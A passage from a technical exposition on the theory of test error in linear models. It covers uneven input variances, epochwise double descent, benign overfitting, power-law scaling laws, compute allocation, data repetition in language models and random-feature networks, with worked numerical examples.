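σ² ≈ ‖y‖²/n − r²

These estimates work even when γ exceeds 1 and the student can reduce its training error to zero, which makes it impossible to estimate the noise from the remaining errors. Stark and Steinberger use a more general version to set the ridge penalty, with about as much computation as one ridge fit, and prove that in large samples the resulting error approaches that of the best penalty. In the isotropic model, the same two estimates also determine the whole test error curve and therefore the best stopping time.

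## What changes when some input directions vary more than others?

Real inputs rarely vary equally in all directions. For example, neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so images differ much more in broad patterns of light and dark than in fine detail. Let Σ be the true covariance matrix of the inputs. Its eigenvalues h₁, …, h_p are the variances of the inputs along p perpendicular directions, and in the isotropic model they all equal 1.

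Gradient flow still learns the directions with large sample eigenvalues first. The test error changes, because an error in a weight now matters in proportion to how much new inputs vary along its direction:

excess error = Σ h_j (β_j − b_j)²

Here β_j and b_j are the components of the student's and the teacher's weights along direction j, and the sum runs over all p directions. The sample eigenvectors generally differ from these directions, so the sample eigenvalues alone no longer determine the error.

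### The error after full training

Below the critical point, unequal variances do not change the excess error of a fully trained student. If an input becomes ten times as large, least squares makes its weight one tenth as large, and the predictions stay the same. The excess error is therefore σ²γ/(1 − γ) for any invertible Σ.

Above the critical point, scale does matter, because a strong direction needs only a small weight to affect the label. The minimum-norm solution therefore relies mostly on strong directions. Hastie and colleagues derive the resulting error for any Σ. In a rearranged form, their formula first determines a number μ from

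Σ h_j/(h_j + μ) = n

and then gives

test error = [σ² + Σ h_j b_j² (μ/(h_j + μ))²] / (1 − D), where D = (1/n) Σ h_j²/(h_j + μ)²

The number μ acts like a ridge penalty and leaves a fraction μ/(h_j + μ) of the signal missing along direction j. The term h_j b_j² is the label variance that comes from that direction. For isotropic inputs, μ = γ − 1 and D = 1/γ, which gives the earlier result. (The variance formula in the paper lacks a factor, c₀ in its notation, that the isotropic case requires.)

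The variance, σ²D/(1 − D), depends only on the eigenvalues of Σ, but the bias also depends on which directions contain the signal. In an example with 100 samples and 200 inputs, the input variance is 9.1 along 20 directions and 0.1 along the other 180, for an average of 1. The signal contributes 5 to the label variance and the noise contributes 1. The excess error is 1.24 if all the signal lies in the high-variance directions and 4.67 if it all lies in the low-variance directions, compared with 3.5 for isotropic inputs. Hastie and colleagues note that when the true weights are equally likely to point in any direction, the error curve resembles the isotropic one.

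### The whole time course

The same test error formula holds for ridge regression with penalty λ if μ solves

λ = μ (1 − (1/n) Σ h_j/(h_j + μ))

This equation is self-consistent: μ depends on a sum that itself contains μ. Bodin and Macris (2022), in *Gradient Flow in the Gaussian Covariate Model*, use an equivalent equation to calculate the error at every training time. Cauchy's integral formula, a standard result in complex analysis, expresses the gradient flow weights at time t as a weighted sum of ridge solutions whose penalties are complex numbers. Since the test error is quadratic in the weights, the calculation needs the average product of the prediction errors of two ridge solutions. If their penalties correspond to μ₁ and μ₂, this product is

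[σ² + Σ h_j b_j² μ₁μ₂/((h_j + μ₁)(h_j + μ₂))] / [1 − (1/n) Σ h_j²/((h_j + μ₁)(h_j + μ₂))]

Integrating this expression and a simpler one with a single penalty gives the test error at any time. Bodin and Macris assume that the relevant averages converge to fixed values as the problem grows.

For isotropic inputs, the self-consistent equation becomes λ = μ(1 − γ/(1 + μ)). Substituting μ = λ(1 + γm) gives the quadratic for m that produced the Marchenko–Pastur law, so the time course is the same as before. After unlimited training without a penalty, λ = 0 and the equation has two solutions, μ = 0 and μ = γ − 1. Bodin and Macris confirm that these give the known errors below and above the critical point, respectively.

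For linear models trained to separate odd from even handwritten digits in the MNIST data set, the predicted curves matched the runs throughout training. The method does not extend easily to networks with several layers. According to *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026), earlier work suggests that exact dynamics for multi-layer linear networks on general anisotropic data are mostly intractable.

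### Test error that falls, rises and falls again

When some directions learn much faster than others, test error can show double descent in training time. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, explain this with a student that has far more samples than weights. The sample covariance is then close to Σ, and the directions separate again:

excess error ≈ Σ [h_j b_j² exp(−2th_j) + (σ²/n)(1 − exp(−th_j))²]

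As training continues, the test error from fitted noise approaches σ²/n in every direction. Weights along low-variance directions fit more noise, but new inputs also vary less in those directions, and the two effects cancel. The test error in each direction follows a U-shaped curve over training time, with its minimum at t = (1/h_j) log(1 + nh_jb_j²/σ²). The total test error is the sum of these curves, so it can fall, rise and fall again when their minima are far apart.

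Suppose there are 1,000 samples, 90 fast directions with variance 1, and 10 slow directions with variance 0.01. Each group contributes 1 to the label variance, and the noise variance is 10.

| Time t | Error, fast group | Error, slow group | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.79 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 1.08 |
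| 240 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| Unlimited | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

By t = 5, the student has fitted nearly all the noise it will fit along the fast directions but has learned little of the slow signal. Stopping when the error begins to rise would miss the lower minimum at t = 240. The approximation slightly underestimates the converged error, whose exact value is 1.11. If the slow group contributed only 0.3 to the label variance, the error would still fall twice, but the early minimum of 0.77 would be lower than the late one of 0.98.

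Heckel and Yilmaz remove the second descent by giving each direction its own step size, so that the error from every direction reaches its minimum at the same time. In this example, steps about 320 times as large along the slow directions would reduce the lowest excess error from 0.99 to 0.56.

The test error can fall, rise and fall again even without label noise. Until the student learns the slow signal, that signal affects the fast directions exactly as label noise would, like the hidden inputs in the misspecified model. Suppose the labels are noiseless, the slow signal has variance R, and the number of fast directions is a fraction γ₁ < 1 of the number of samples. If the two speeds differ enough, the error levels off for a while at R/(1 − γ₁). For example, if γ₁ = 1/2 and the fast and slow signals each have variance 1, the error starts at 2, falls to about 1.4, climbs back to 2 and then,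 if there are fewer weights than samples, falls to zero.

In *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021) derive approximate closed formulas for such a two-group student and state their main results for noiseless labels. They replace training for time t with a ridge penalty proportional to 1/t, then track the student's alignment with the teacher and the size of its weights. Both rise as the student fits the fast features, and the alignment improves again later as it learns the slow ones. If the features differ in scale by a factor of 100,000, the second descent takes so long that the test error curve looks like ordinary overtraining.

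The isotropic model has slow directions too, but they amplify label noise the most, so they produce no second descent. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, changed only this feature of the model by restricting the noise to directions with sample eigenvalues of at least 1. Double descent in training time then appeared near γ = 1 once the noise exceeded a threshold. Above a second threshold, the early minimum was lower than the later one. The model is artificial because ordinary label noise also affects the slow directions, but it shows that a second descent requires slow directions with useful signal and little noise.

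### More than two descents

The same mechanism can produce several peaks as the number of samples grows. Bodin and Macris study K equally large groups of directions with very different variances. Each group contributes equally to the label, and the labels have no noise. With K = 3, the error at n = p/3 and n = 2p/3 diverges as the gaps between the variances grow.

At n = p/3, there are as many samples as directions in the strongest group. The student is at a critical point for that group, and signal from the other two groups acts as noise. If predicting zero gives a test error of 1, the limiting formula gives 2.5 at n = p/2, between the peaks, and 0.39 at n = 0.9p. There is no third peak at n = p, because no weaker group is left to act as noise. Bodin and Macris also found several descents over training time at n = p, since the student learns each group on a different timescale.

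### A limited time for detecting the signal

In *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026) study when the student's weights reveal the teacher's direction. Their student predicts a vector, so its weights form a matrix, and the teacher's matrix contains a single direction. They add the student's matrix to its transpose and look for one eigenvalue separate from the rest. If there is one, its eigenvector overlaps with the teacher's direction.

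When the inputs form a fast and a slow group, the outcome depends on the strength of the signal. A weak signal never produces a separate eigenvalue, while a strong one produces an eigenvalue that stays separate. At intermediate strengths, the eigenvalue emerges as the fast group learns and disappears again when noise from the slow group spreads out the other eigenvalues. Simulations with 500 inputs matched the predicted eigenvalues, and the same three outcomes appeared when the input variances followed a continuous distribution.

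The temporary outcome vanishes when the inputs are nearly isotropic, so early stopping helps detect the direction only when the data are sufficiently anisotropic. Coeurdoux and colleagues conclude from this that early stopping is useful only for such data, but it also lowers test error in the isotropic model when the labels are noisy.

### Do slow features explain double descent in networks?

Explanations of double descent in model size do not carry over easily to training time. A larger linear student can fit noise with less harm to test error because it spreads the noise over more directions, but longer training adds no directions. For the same explanation to work, gradient descent would first have to memorise the noise in a way that raises test error, then rearrange the weights to memorise it harmlessly, which seems implausible. A penalty on the weights doesn't obviously make this more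 plausible, because it acts from the first step and not only after memorisation.

In a linear model, the fitted noise along each sample eigenvector only grows during training, and the eigenvectors stay fixed. The variance part of the test error therefore never falls during training, whatever the input covariance Σ is. Any second descent must come from the bias, which can fall late in training as the model learns slow features.

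Several experiments suggest something similar happens in neural networks. Heckel and Yilmaz trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after randomising 20% of the labels. The variance kept rising throughout training, even though the test error fell, rose and fell again. The last layer learned faster than the others, and giving it a smaller step size removed the double descent and lowered the best test error. Using smaller steps in the later half of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, also removed double descent.

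Stephenson and Lee removed the slow features by reducing the CIFAR-10 training images to their 100 strongest directions, which hold 90% of the variance. Double descent in ResNet-18 disappeared and the test error increased, as one would expect if the weak directions contained useful signal. They also found the two noise thresholds that their linear model predicts. No network they tested showed double descent with less than 2.5% of labels randomised. At 10%, the wider networks did, but their error was lower at the early minimum than at the later one. In ResNet-18 with 15% noisy labels, Pezeshki and colleagues found that weak weight decay gave double descent and moderate weight decay gave a single U-shaped curve, as in their formulas.

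Double descent in training time also depends on network size. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports it only for convolutional networks large enough to fit their noisy training data. The test error of smaller networks did not fall within 4,000 passes through the data. Depth may also contribute, since *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) identifies a possible additional cause that single-layer models lack.

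*Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (Kubo, Uda and Iida, 2026) most directly challenges the slow-features explanation. Kubo and colleagues trained fully connected networks with three, five and seven layers on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels, and measured the loss separately on correctly and wrongly labelled examples. For about the first 100 passes through the training data, the seven-layer network learned only the correct labels. It then began to fit the wrong ones, and its test loss rose until about pass 7,000. After that the test loss fell, although the network still fitted the wrong labels. The smaller networks eventually fitted the wrong labels equally well, but their test loss showed no second descent. Kubo and colleagues argue that differences in learning speed cannot explain why a network predicts well while fitting the noise almost perfectly.

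This argument does rule out the two-group student in the table, which has too few weights to memorise its data. Memorisation also limits the learning of slow features in general, because with squared loss, learning stops once every training error is zero. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that fast features could reduce the training loss so much that slow ones become practically impossible to learn. In the seven-layer network, however, the second descent began before the training loss reached its lowest level, so the remaining errors could still drive learning. Slow features therefore resolve the objection about training time, but they do not explain how a network can memorise noise without spoiling its predictions.

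### How a model can fit noise at little cost

When the inputs have a few strong directions and very many weak ones, the minimum-norm linear model can fit every noisy label exactly and still have an excess error that approaches zero as the sample grows. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) call this benign overfitting in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*.

Put the variances in decreasing order. Two effective ranks describe the directions left after removing the k strongest:

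r_k = (Σ h_i)/h_(k+1) and R_k = (Σ h_i)²/Σ h_i²

The sums run over i > k, and r_k is unrelated to the signal strength r². If all the remaining variances are equal, both ranks equal the number of remaining directions. Otherwise they are smaller, and r_k ≤ R_k ≤ r_k². *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) explains that when the effective rank is large, the student can spread the cost of overfitting evenly over many directions.

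Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a fixed multiple of n. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, if k* is small enough compared with n, the variance is within constant factors of

σ² (k*/n + n/R_k*)

The first term is the usual error from estimating k* weights. The second is the error from fitting the remaining noise with the weak directions. Both terms also follow from the general formula. Each strong direction adds about 1/n to D. In the weak directions, μ is far larger than h_j and roughly equal to their total variance divided by n, so these directions together add about n/R_k*. The bias is also small if r₀, the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction, is small compared with n.

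In one example, there are 1,000 samples, 20 directions with variance 1 and 100,000 with variance 0.0001, and all the signal lies in the strong directions. Then k* = 20 and R_k* = 100,000, so the estimated variance is (0.02 + 0.01)σ². The general formula also gives 0.030σ², plus a bias of only 0.0001r². A student that used only the 20 strong inputs would have an excess error of 0.020σ², so memorising all 1,000 noisy labels adds only about 1% of the noise variance to the test error.

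Fitting the label noise adds little test error because each training input's component in the weak directions has a squared length of about 10 and is almost perpendicular to the other inputs' components. To fit a label error ε, the weights can move by ε/10 times this component. A new input typically has an inner product of only about 0.03 with it, so the prediction for that input changes by about 0.003ε. The squared changes from all 1,000 examples add up to about 0.01σ².

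Bartlett and colleagues prove that if the variances form a fixed infinite sequence i^(−a) log^(−b)(i + 1), overfitting is benign only when a = 1 and b > 1, so that the total variance is barely finite. Even then, *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026) gives a rate of 1/√(log n) for n samples, so going from a thousand samples to a million improves the guarantee by a factor of only 1.4.

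Benign overfitting is much easier when the number of inputs grows faster than the number of samples, n. The variances of the strong directions can then fall exponentially, as long as every input also has a little independent noise. The total variance of that noise must be small compared with n, but not exponentially small.

### Many noisy measurements of the same variables

Extra inputs dilute the signal in the isotropic model, but they help in a latent-space model described by Hastie and colleagues. A small number d of hidden variables determine the label, apart from noise, and each input is a random combination of them plus its own independent noise. Σ then has d strong directions, which contain all the signal in the inputs. Each added input is another noisy measurement of the same hidden variables.

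The table compares the two models for r² = 5 and σ² = 1. The latent model has one hidden variable for every ten samples. The hidden variables together contribute 1 to the variance of every input, and independent noise contributes another 1. The latent model's errors come from the general formula, with the part of the signal that cannot be recovered from the inputs treated as noise.

| γ | Latent-space model | Isotropic model |
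|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.61 | 3.50 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 4.61 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 4.96 |
| Unlimited | 0.14 | 5.00 |

In the latent model, the best underparameterised student has an excess error of about 2.2, and the error is already lower than this at γ = 2. Hastie and colleagues find that for natural parameter choices, the error falls steadily above the critical point and is lowest as γ tends to infinity. This is closer to the behaviour of large neural networks than the isotropic curve is.

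They also find that, with many more parameters than samples, the best ridge penalty tends to zero. This happens because the independent noise in the inputs already acts as a penalty. As γ grows, the minimum-norm solution approaches ridge regression on the hidden variables with a penalty of d/n. The best penalty for that regression would be d/n divided by the SNR, so when the SNR exceeds 1, the built-in penalty is already too strong and any explicit penalty would increase the error. In the example, the best penalty on the hidden variables would give an excess error of 0.11, compared with 0.14 for the minimum-norm solution, which fits every noisy label exactly.

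## How do model size, data and training time trade off?

In images and text, the variances of the input directions fall smoothly, roughly as a power of their rank, rather than forming widely separated groups as in the earlier examples of uneven inputs. With such inputs, the linear model's excess error also falls as a power of model size, data and training time. Researchers have measured similar relations, called scaling laws, in large neural networks, and use them to decide how large a model to train and for how long.

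### From power-law inputs to power-law error

We rank the directions by variance and assume that direction k has variance k^(−a) and contributes k^(−b) to the label variance, where a and b are now fixed exponents. The total signal is finite only if b exceeds 1. A larger b puts more of the signal in the high-variance directions. When b = a, the true weights have the same typical size in every direction.

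With unlimited data and parameters, label noise has no effect, and the excess error is

Σ k^(−b) exp(−2t k^(−a))

Direction k has a time constant of k^a, so by time t the student has learned roughly the first t^(1/a) directions. The signal beyond the first K directions adds up to about K^(−(b−1))/(b−1). Setting K = t^(1/a) shows that the error falls as t^(−(b−1)/a). Replacing the sum with an integral also gives the constant:

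time-limited error ≈ (1/a) Γ((b−1)/a) (2t)^(−(b−1)/a)

where Γ is the gamma function. If model size is the limit instead, a student that uses the first p directions and learns them fully has an error of

size-limited error ≈ p^(−(b−1))/(b−1)

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, use this argument to interpret a more detailed calculation, in which the student sees p random mixtures of the directions. Without label noise, n examples determine about n directions, so the data-limited error falls as n^(−(b−1)), with the same exponent as for model size. Time has a different exponent because the number of directions learned grows only as t^(1/a). These results hold for b below 2a + 1. (Their paper swaps the letters a and b.)

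The exponents a and b are assumptions, and they determine the exponents of the error. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) states that its theory takes power-law variances from observations of natural data and derives the scaling of the loss from them. The linear model therefore does not explain why data have power-law variances.

With finitely many directions and no label noise, the power law ends once training reaches the weakest direction, and the error then falls exponentially. *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (2026) argues that practical training of very large models stops long before this point.

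### Dividing a fixed compute budget

Each training step takes a number of operations proportional to p, and for a fixed step size the number of steps is proportional to t. Compute is therefore proportional to C = pt. For a fixed compute budget, a larger student can represent more of the signal but has less time to learn it.

Take a = 2 and b = 1.5, for which the time-limited error is 1.52t^(−1/4) and the size-limited error is 2p^(−1/2). An untrained student has an excess error of 2.61. With unlimited data and C = 1,000,000, the possible splits include:

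| Parameters p | Time t | Error from missing directions | Error from unfinished training | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20,000 | 0.281 | 0.000 | 0.281 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.200 | 0.003 | 0.202 |
| 160 | 6,250 | 0.158 | 0.027 | 0.185 |
| 300 | 3,333 | 0.115 | 0.087 | 0.202 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.208 | 0.271 |

The best student has about 160 parameters. At t = 6,250, it has recovered only 22% of the signal in its weakest direction, but most of its error comes from directions it lacks, so training it to convergence would waste compute.

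For other budgets, the best choices are p ≈ 1.59C^(1/3) and t ≈ 0.63C^(2/3), which give an error of 1.85C^(−1/6). With eight times the compute, it is best to use twice the parameters and train for four times as long, which lowers the error by 29%. Halving the error takes 64 times the compute.

For general exponents, the time and size limits balance when t is proportional to p^a, which gives

p ∝ C^(1/(a+1)), t ∝ C^(a/(a+1)), excess error ∝ C^(−(b−1)/(a+1))

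The split depends on a but not on b. When the weak directions are weaker, they take longer to learn, so more of the budget should go to training time. Bordelon and colleagues derive the same rule and find that, at equal compute, one larger model outperforms the averaged predictions of several smaller ones. Averaging reduces variance but does not recover the signal that every small model misses.

They tested the rule on residual networks trained to tell animate from inanimate objects in CIFAR-5M, a large set of small images. For a linear approximation of the networks around their initial weights, they measured a ≈ 2.0 and b ≈ 1.15. With these values, the rule predicts an error proportional to C^(−0.05), which closely matches the error of the linearised networks. Networks that learned their own features improved faster with compute.

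### When other errors set the best split

Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024) show in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* that this rule covers only some combinations of a and b. Their student also receives random mixtures of the directions, and it is trained by stochastic gradient descent on fresh examples with noiseless labels. Mixing spreads a small part of the strong directions over many slow ones, which adds an error of order t^(−(1−1/a))/p. The noise from computing each step on a few random examples adds a further error of order t^(−(2−1/a)).

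Either can matter when most of the signal lies in strong directions, because the ordinary time-limited error then falls quickly. For a > 1 there are three cases:

| Signal exponent | What determines the best split | Best p | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| b < a + 1 | Time and model size | C^(1/(a+1)) | C^(−(b−1)/(a+1)) |
| a + 1 < b < 2a | Time and mixing | C^((b−a)/b) | C^(−(b−1)/b) |
| b > 2a | Step noise and mixing | C^(1/2) | C^(−(1−1/(2a))) |

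Four more cases have a < 1, so the total input variance grows without limit as directions are added. In three of the seven cases, the best p grows as √C regardless of the exponents. This matches the Chinchilla rule, Hoffmann and colleagues' (2022) recommendation to increase a language model's parameters and training data in equal proportion.

Paquette and colleagues warn that a straight line fitted to measured scaling results can predict the wrong error for much larger models. The exponents were still changing at the sizes their simulations reached with a day of computing on one A100 graphics processor.

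### Why one pass over fresh data cannot overtrain

Suppose each training step uses a new example. In a direction with variance h, a step of size η multiplies the expected distance to the true weight by 1 − ηh, and label noise adds a random error of variance η²σ²h. Later examples have independent noise, so on average they shrink this error too. The shrinking and the new noise balance when the error variance is about ησ²/2 per weight, which adds about ησ²/2 times the total input variance to the test error.

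This noise floor vanishes as the step size η approaches zero, leaving the bias, which can only fall with time. When there is little signal and the steps are large, the test error can rise towards the floor. Smaller steps prevent this. But with repeated passes over the data, the same label errors pull the weights in the same direction every time, however small the steps.

The noise floor makes the step size matter in one-pass training. With a constant step size η, n examples give a training time of ηn. In the example with a = 2 and b = 1.5, the constant step size that best balances slow learning against noise gives an error of order n^(−0.2). *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) reports that decreasing the step size steeply enough during training gives an error of order n^(−(b−1)/a), or n^(−0.25) here. The exponent for data therefore depends on the step-size schedule as well as on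 a and b.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, prove a joint law for model size and data with noisy labels. For b = a, a falling step size and one pass, the excess error is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

p^(−(a−1)) + n^(−(a−1)/a)

In statistical theory, test error usually includes a variance term that grows with model size. Here, that term is of order min(p, n^(1/a))/n, which is never of larger order than the other two terms together. Increasing model size therefore does not increase the order of the test error, and the variance would not appear as a separate term in a formula fitted to measured errors. In simulations with a = 2, the fitted exponents were 1.07 for model size and 0.49 for data, compared with predictions of 1 and 0.5.

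Fits to language models have the same form. Lin and colleagues quote two such fits. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, and Besiroglu and colleagues later re-estimated them as 0.35 and 0.37. In the linear model, the model-size exponent divided by the data exponent equals a, so the first pair implies a ≈ 1.2 and the second a ≈ 0.95. The theorem requires a > 1, so only the first fit is consistent with the linear explanation.

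### How much repetition helps a linear model

If gradient descent reuses n noisy examples, each of the roughly t^(1/a) directions it has learned by time t adds about σ²/n to the excess error, so the variance is of order σ²t^(1/a)/n. For a = 2, b = 1.5 and σ² = 1, a large student has

excess error ≈ 1.52t^(−1/4) + 1.04√t/n

as long as it has learned far fewer than n directions. The best stopping time is about 0.66n^(4/3), where the error is 2.5n^(−1/3). With a million examples, stopping at t = n gives an error of 0.049, and training 66 times as long lowers it to 0.025. Beyond that, further training increases the error.

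For general exponents, the best training time is of order n^(a/b), which gives an error of order n^(−(b−1)/b). One pass over the data corresponds to a training time of at most order n, which is too short when a exceeds b. Wu and colleagues found this weakness of one-pass training for signal in weak directions. When b exceeds a, one pass with a suitable step size achieves the best error exponent.

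In *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025) prove that when stochastic gradient descent repeatedly draws from the same examples and a is at least b, up to about n^(a/b−1) passes give an error of the same order as training on fresh data for the same number of steps. In their simulations with a = 2 and b = 1.5, the fitted exponents were close to the predicted −0.33 for repeated passes and −0.25 for one pass.

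In this setting, reusing examples reduces the amount of data needed but not the compute. The best error for a compute budget C has the same exponent with or without reuse, but training with reuse needs about C^(b/(a+1)) examples instead of C^(a/(a+1)). For a = 2 and b = 1.5, that is C^0.5 instead of C^0.67. *Less Data, Faster Training* (2026) shows that in some other problems, repeating a smaller data set also reduces the number of training steps.

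A match in order of magnitude doesn't determine how much a second pass helps. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) defines the effective reuse rate as the factor by which a data set must grow for one pass over the larger set to match K passes over the original. The paper compares one-pass and K-pass training using the best constant step size for each.

For a fixed number of inputs, all with variance above some minimum, the reuse rate is close to K while K is far below log n. As K increases further, the rate levels off at a value proportional to log n. This growth with n depends on keeping the step size constant. If the step size instead falls suitably over time, one pass already comes within a constant factor of the best possible error, so the reuse rate cannot keep growing with n.

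The second model imitates text, in which a few words are common and most are rare. Each input contains one feature, and there is no label noise. The reuse rate is again close to K at first, but its ceiling grows as a power of n. Extra passes help the model finish learning only those features that occur in the sample. When the probability of the i-th feature fell as i^(−3.5) and its squared size as 1/i, the predicted ceiling was proportional to n^0.286 and the simulated ceiling to n^0.279.

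### Repeated data in language models

Language models train on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a full pass over the data is an epoch. The best-known study of repetition is by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023). In the summary given by *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), up to about four epochs cost almost nothing compared with fresh data, substantial gains continue to about 16, and gains end at about 40. Their formula counts K epochs over U unique tokens as

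U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − exp(−(K − 1)/15.4)))

fresh tokens. Four epochs are worth 3.7 times the unique data, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16.4 times.

This formula gives the same multiple for every data set, but the linear results predict that larger data sets benefit from more repetition. Yan and colleagues tested this prediction with a model of 0.3 billion parameters on 0.2 to 2 billion unique tokens. For a billion tokens, the reuse rate fell to 75% of K at about 5.2 epochs, and this number of epochs rose with the logarithm of the data size. The increase agrees with the linear prediction, although the data sizes span only a factor of ten.

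Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly by comparing models trained on repeated data with models of the same size trained for one epoch on various amounts of fresh data. In the second epoch, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. Repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, after about 2.7(D/N)^0.24 epochs, where D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters. This is four to five epochs for up to 20 training tokens per parameter and about ten epochs for 300 tokens per parameter.

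Repetition can also do harm, which Muennighoff and colleagues' formula cannot represent. In about a quarter of Chai and Xiong's repeated runs that they could compare with a single epoch on the same amount of unique data, the repeated run ended with a higher test loss. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore treat repeated tokens as fresh and add a separate penalty. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to

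(K − 1) × N/U

Even this version, with one fitted constant, fit the runs much better than the earlier formula, including on Muennighoff and colleagues' own data. Chai and Xiong found that the extra loss grows as the 1.07 power of nearly the same quantity. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, likewise found that formulas with separate terms for model size and data are a poor fit to runs that repeat data.

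The penalty resembles the variance of the linear model. N/U is the number of parameters per unique token, much like γ, and a linear student that has learned all its directions has a variance of about σ²γ when γ is small. But the penalty and the variance depend differently on the number of epochs. In the power-law model, K passes over n examples add a variance proportional to (K − 1)K^(1/a−1) compared with one pass over Kn fresh examples. For a = 2, this extra variance grows about fivefold between 2 and 16 epochs, whereas Chai and Xiong's formula gives an 18-fold increase. Repetition seems to become harmful faster in language models, although the numbers are not strictly comparable because the loss for language models is cross-entropy, not squared error.

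Model size also affects the best training time differently in language models and in the linear model. With a billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 15.3 for a language model of 127 million parameters to 3.6 for one of 2 billion. When Chai and Xiong increased the unique data in proportion to the model, the best number of epochs stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 on web text. In the linear model, a larger student has more slow directions to learn, so its best training time rises with p until the data become the limit. The linear model thus predicts the benefit of larger data sets but does not explain why larger language models should repeat a fixed data set fewer times.

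This difference affects how to use compute when data are scarce. With 500 million unique tokens and a limit of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the law of Lovelace and colleagues predicted that a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for 3 epochs would do best. That model reached a perplexity of 17.7, where lower is better. The earlier formula predicted that 950 million parameters and 7 epochs would do best, but that model reached 19.3.

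In their experiments, weight decay at ten times the standard setting reduced the repetition penalty by about 70%. A ridge penalty has a similar effect in the linear model.

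## Which neural networks follow the linear prediction?

A network that trains only its output weights is a linear regression on the activities of its hidden units, so the earlier equations apply to it directly. A very wide network that trains all its weights is also almost linear, because each weight barely changes during training. Neither case covers narrower networks that train all their weights, but in simulations they also overtrain most when they have about as many parameters as training samples.

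### Training only the last layer

Suppose a network has one hidden layer of m units. Unit i computes a nonlinear function φᵢ(x) of the input, and the network predicts the sum of wᵢφᵢ(x). A common choice for φᵢ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which takes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs it if it is positive and zero otherwise. When the weights inside the units are random and never change, researchers call the φᵢ random features.

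Gradient descent trains only the output weights w, so this is linear regression with the vector φ(x) in place of x. The number of hidden units, m, replaces p, and the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ replaces the input covariance. The component of w along each eigenvector of the sample version of this matrix still follows its own equation, and when m exceeds n, w doesn't change along at least m − n directions. However, the features vary by different amounts, and there may be no combination of them that reproduces the teacher's rule.

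Advani and Saxe split the converged test error of such a student into three parts. The approximation error is what would remain with unlimited data. The null-space error comes from useful directions that the training examples do not reach, and it appears only when m exceeds n. The overfitting error comes from the finite sample and peaks at m = n.

The approximation error, which is the part of the teacher's rule that the student cannot learn, acts like label noise. Advani and Saxe tested this by training students on 50 examples from a noiseless teacher with 20 ReLUs, averaging over 500 trials. When they replaced the approximation error with Gaussian noise of the same variance, the test error stayed about the same. Widening the student reduces this effective noise until m reaches n, after which the noise levels off. Any further improvement in test error comes from the growing gap between zero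 and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue.

Advani and Saxe used 1,000 samples, 100 inputs and 500, 1,000 or 2,000 random ReLUs. They found that the small eigenvalues approximately follow a rescaled Marchenko–Pastur law and reach zero only with 1,000 ReLUs. A separate cluster of 100 larger eigenvalues, as many as there are inputs, does not fit the law.

Gaussian equivalence, a result from random matrix theory, explains both groups. In large systems, nonlinear features have the same covariance eigenvalues as linear functions of the inputs with independent noise added. The linear parts produce the large eigenvalues, and the noise produces the rest. According to *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the equivalence requires that the data have no heavy tails and that their variance stay bounded in every direction. Hastie and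 colleagues' latent-space model has the same structure, with the network's inputs as the hidden variables.

*Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents* (2021) derives the whole test error curve for large random-feature networks under gradient flow. The test error at the critical point dips at first, and the peak there forms only later, as in the isotropic model.

### A noisy teacher with 30 hidden units

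Advani and Saxe tested the linear prediction on a teacher network with 15 inputs and 30 ReLUs. They generated 300 training examples with Gaussian inputs and label noise at an SNR of 1. They trained only the output weights of student networks with between 1 and 16,326 random ReLUs, and averaged every result over 50 random seeds.

Overtraining was worst near 300 hidden units, where trainable parameters equal samples. Larger students overtrained less than those near the peak. When each student stopped at its best time, the test error kept falling with size, and the largest student did best. It had 54 hidden units for every training example and 544 times as many as the teacher. (The paper gives 344 times, which does not match its own numbers.)

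In the isotropic linear model, the test error at the best stopping time rises with γ. In the neural network setting, by contrast, the teacher stays the same while the student grows, so extra features improve the approximation, as in the misspecified model.

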